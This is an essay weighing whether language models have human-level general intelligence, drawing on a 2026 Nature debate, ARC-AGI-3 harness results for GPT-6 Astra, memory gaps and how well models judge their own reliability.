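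A score of 81% on GPQA Diamond is good evidence that a person can also solve simple visual puzzles, but we would have to test a machine with the same score on those puzzles to know whether it can solve them.

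## If people may offset weaknesses, may machines?

Suppose researchers gave a machine every test they could think of, and it scored very high on many and very low on many others. People still call the hypothetical student generally intelligent despite her 36 in French. Anyone who takes the machine's low scores as evidence against its general intelligence therefore needs a reason for treating it differently.

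Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, see no good reason. Their argument for equal treatment goes roughly like this:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. No person is expert in everything, so a definition that demanded this would exclude nearly everyone and could not be a definition of general intelligence.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem solving, and should judge machines in the same way.
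4. By that standard, current language models have enough breadth and depth to qualify.

They use clear cases to decide how much is enough. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the comment at length, people are a clear case of general intelligence and a pocket calculator is a clear case of its absence, however well it calculates. Johnson reports that their highest level of evidence is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say that the best models have reached the two levels below it, the higher of which includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. Most people would never reach that level, so in this respect they ask more of machines than of people.

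The first step, that people have general intelligence, is an assumption. Chen and colleagues say so in a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes in his reply on Daily Nous. They mention the view that not even people have general intelligence, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. They also think Alan Turing would have shared their assumption. Easwaran doubts this, because Turing's 1950 paper asks whether machines can think and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title.

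The comment therefore doesn't support the claim that test scores prove people are generally intelligent. At most it shows that if people with uneven abilities are generally intelligent, then so are machines with similar evidence in their favour. Someone certain that language models lack general intelligence could accept this and conclude that people lack it too. Most critics instead deny that the evidence is similar.

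### Does equal treatment mean equal evidence?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that it matters who or what produced an answer. A large enough table of stored replies could carry on any typed conversation without being intelligent. He compares the problem to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that a pear grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make imitation pears.

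This is a good objection to judging people and machines by the same evidence. As with the law exam, the same test result can be a reliable sign of wider ability in people and a poor one in machines. But it doesn't follow that machines must meet a higher standard. An examiner can require the same abilities of both and run more checks on the machine.

The table proves less about language models, because they are far too small to store a reply to every possible conversation and must produce their answers in some other way. Maudlin replies that language models show how small an unintelligent system can be, but that assumes they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

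In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that we explain people's clever behaviour by their intelligence because we have no other explanation, whereas we already have one for language models, which engineers optimised to predict the next piece of text. This seems a weak reason to hold machines to a different standard. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of neurons, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. The explanation for language models is also less complete than Vannacci suggests. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

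Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, finds it circular to build a system to pass certain tests and then judge it by those tests. This is a serious worry for any test that developers could prepare for, but less so for problems that are new to both the developers and the machine.

Three other critics, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, replied in *Nature* with *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026) and published a longer version online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. There they say that the comment confuses high test scores with the flexibility that AGI originally meant. Their best illustration is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody took this as a sign of flexible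 reasoning.

They also argue that generally intelligent machines would have had a larger effect on the economy. This evidence is weaker because two of the automation analyses they cite date from 2023, before the models in question existed, and because firms can be slow to adopt even very capable technology.

Other critics think the comment excuses the wrong weaknesses. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that the comment defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then calls it anthropocentric bias when critics say that some of those tasks involve controlling a body. The comment's example is Stephen Hawking, who could barely move and was obviously intelligent. His case shows that intelligence doesn't require movement, much as the deaf test-taker's shows that it doesn't require hearing. It doesn't justify excluding everything else a machine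 can't do, because then every machine would count as generally intelligent.

A philosopher's blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the comment's question is partly yes and partly no. This seems right, but it doesn't specify which of these abilities a machine can do without.

### Capability contortions

The weaknesses that most worry Hendrycks and colleagues are the ones that a machine's strengths hide. They call such workarounds "capability contortions".

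In Hendrycks and colleagues' main example, a long context stands in for long-term memory. A model's context is all the text it can take into account at once, which they treat as a kind of working memory. A programmer who wants help with a large project can put all its code into the context, so the model seems to know the project. But the model has stored nothing, so the programmer has to supply the code again next time. They think real long-term memory might take the form of an added component that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience.

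Search is their other example. Many systems look up documents before they answer, which makes them less likely to invent facts. Hendrycks and colleagues think this conceals two weaknesses: the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory of its own experiences. Search can find the capital of Mongolia, but it can't find a user's request last Tuesday for shorter answers unless somebody saved it.

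One objection is that step-by-step written reasoning is also a contortion. A model that cannot solve a problem at once may solve it by writing out intermediate steps, using its strength in producing text to make up for a weakness in reasoning. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in an automatic mode that could reason this way, and they count success on unfamiliar problems as reasoning ability. If a model may use text to make up for weak reasoning, it is unclear why it may not do the same for weak memory.

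People do the same when they multiply large numbers on paper. Doctors rely on patients' records, and lawyers ask colleagues about areas of law they don't know. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, who regard human intelligence as mainly collective, would presumably see this as normal rather than cheating. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything important in a notebook he always carries, and argued that the notebook is part of his memory.

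Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that most people use notebooks in addition to a memory that works. Without her notes, the doctor would still remember a good deal about yesterday's patients. But taking away aids doesn't separate real abilities from false ones, because the mathematician would also lose much of her ability without paper.

It may be more useful to ask how far a workaround goes before it fails. Written reasoning has taken models from school arithmetic to very difficult mathematics. Long contexts work well for an afternoon's programming but, as Hendrycks and colleagues object, not for work that lasts weeks. Long contexts are also expensive, which is a reason to look for something better, but not a reason to deny that models using them have the ability.

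### Which ARC-AGI-3 score belongs to GPT-6 Astra?

In September 2026 the makers of ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games without instructions, published two sets of results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The best score was 62.7% in one set and 99.9% in the other. The two sets used different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it keeps from one step to the next.

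As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface. With it, Astra can carry forward only the visible notes it selects. In one game, for example, it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context-management features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations to fit the context window.

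| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as wide at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points more on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness, so keeping track of the game evidently mattered more than thinking hard about each move.

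An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness at that time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize itself published both of Astra's scores.

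Using the Standard harness is a little like playing a game while forgetting your train of thought after each move, with only a notebook to help. The people who tried the games for ARC Prize had no notebook, but they could remember what they had been thinking. The Provider Adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. Even Astra's lower score, 62.7%, may not be below the human average. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, although Astra's score is for a different, semi-private set.

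The Standard harness is better for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%. The Next Web admits that it was one of many outlets that compared 7.8% with 99.9%.

The Next Web concludes that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system and not to the model. In a sense this is true of both scores, because no model can play without some harness. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) goes further and doubts that "an LLM" is a definite thing that could be intelligent. On this view, people decide whether to count two versions of a model, or two conversations with it, as one mind or several. But a claim about general intelligence can specify which model, software and memory it covers, and the boundaries of a person with a notebook are slightly unclear too.

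It also matters whether the extra software helps with tasks in general or only with the test. Any developer can use OpenAI's features for managing context, and they would be useful in many kinds of work, so it is reasonable to credit the model and these features together with the 99.9%. If the designers of a harness had written the rules of the games into it, they would deserve part of the credit for the score. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own programs, such as a maze solver, and treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

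The higher score is strong evidence that a workaround for memory can be good enough for learning a new game from scratch. It doesn't show that Astra would remember the game a month later. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

### Are the gaps deeper?

Even a fair comparison might show that machines are uneven in a way that people are not. Their weaknesses may be more severe. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, whereas healthy adults rarely score zero on a test of any basic ability.

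Some people do have complete gaps, however, including the deaf test-taker and some people with congenital amusia. Neither condition counts against their general intelligence, so the depth of a gap alone cannot justify a stricter rule for machines.

Some of the strangest failures aren't especially deep either. A commenter on Leiter Reports says the statistician Gary Smith asked language models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal well but might attach the word "ear" to a foot. A child could do better, but few other tasks depend on labelling a possum. Another commenter blames the way developers had joined separate systems for vision and language, and expects the problem to disappear within one to three years. The failure would matter much more if it came from a general inability to connect words with things, and only tests on many other tasks could show whether it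 did.

### Do the gaps lie in basic faculties?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its power. If so, a machine that lacks long-term memory would be more limited than a person who doesn't know French.

The best human evidence comes from Henry Molaison, who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, when he was 27. Afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. Two years later his IQ was 112, which is above average. He could hold a conversation and do puzzles, but he needed care for the rest of his life.

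Molaison's case supports both sides. Most people would hesitate to say that surgery had removed his general intelligence. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with memory disorders and takes the same view of both. On the other hand, Molaison had spent 27 years learning before he lost the ability, much as a language model learns during training and is then largely fixed. Someone who had never been able to store a memory would not have learned vocabulary or arithmetic, and would not have scored 112 on an IQ test.

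A missing basic faculty is as good a reason to doubt a person's ability to do a wide range of tasks as a machine's. But a machine needs more testing, because nobody can take its basic faculties for granted.

### Can practice close the gaps?

The student may have got 36 in French because she had too little time to study it. A language model's low score is much harder to excuse this way, since its training includes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. For a similar reason, a commenter on Leiter Reports complains that the *Nature* comment sets too low a standard. The commenter argues that no person has a machine's data, memory or supply of energy, and that a person who did would presumably do at least as well.

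This is a fair point about subjects that the training covered thoroughly, because a model that still fails at them probably has a real limitation. But developers also leave some abilities out. For example, GPT-4 could not take in sound, but GPT-5 could.

Such improvements are not quite practice, though. GPT-5 is better at mathematics than GPT-4 in the way that a pupil with better teaching may outperform an earlier pupil. ARC-AGI-3 involves something closer to practice by a single system. Astra needed fewer actions there than the median human on 96% of levels, even though ARC Prize calculated the median only from players who completed the level. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark."

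The model retains what it learned only while the software around it keeps the record. Even Molaison, who could not remember his earlier attempts, became good over several days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. A language model with fixed parameters could keep such a skill only as notes, and some skills are hard to write down.

Chen and colleagues argue that slow learning does not make a mind less intelligent. A chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi replies on Daily Nous that the gap between infants and language models is too wide for this comparison, because infants learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the data that the models use. The chess example also covers only what the two masters can already do. If both had to learn an unfamiliar game, their speed of learning would matter a great deal.

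Of the proposed differences, the ability to keep learning gives the best reason to treat a machine's low score more severely than a person's. The student could be much better at French in a year, while a machine that cannot retain what it learns will not improve until its developers change it. But that limit does not cancel what the machine can already do. The same reason would also apply to a person who could not learn from experience, and would not apply to a machine that could.

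### Does the system notice its gaps?

The student knows her French is poor, so she would ask for help before signing a contract in French. A machine that could not tell where it was weak would be much harder to rely on, even if its average were higher. One commenter on Daily Nous makes this point, claiming that a philosophy professor could say roughly which of her answers to trust, whereas a language model's mistakes are completely unpredictable.

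In a 2025 experiment by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. They often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers, even when the material stated that the evidence was uncertain.

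"Completely unpredictable" is still too strong. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that large language models could often estimate whether they would get a question right. People's insight into their own abilities is also limited. A 2012 review found a correlation of only about 0.33 between people's ratings of their own cognitive abilities and their test scores. In a 1999 study, people whose scores put them, on average, at the 12th percentile guessed that they were at the 62nd.

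The problem also seems to be shrinking in machines. The company Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The Next Web reports that this rate fell from 92% to 51% with Astra. Comparing this with the human rate would require giving people the same questions. OpenAI reports a rate of 4.2% on its own test, but two Stanford researchers complained that the test's documentation does not even give the number of questions.

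Poor awareness of one's own gaps hardly rules out general intelligence, since many intelligent people are overconfident. It does make offsetting less useful in practice, because a strength in one area helps little if nobody knows when the system has moved outside it. Suppose a model can answer 80 questions out of 100. If it answered 92% of the other 20 wrongly and declined the rest, it would give about 18 wrong answers, and 82% of its answers would be right. If it answered only 51% of them wrongly and declined the rest, it would give about 10 wrong answers, and 89% of its answers would be right. It would score 80 either way on an exam that counted only correct answers.
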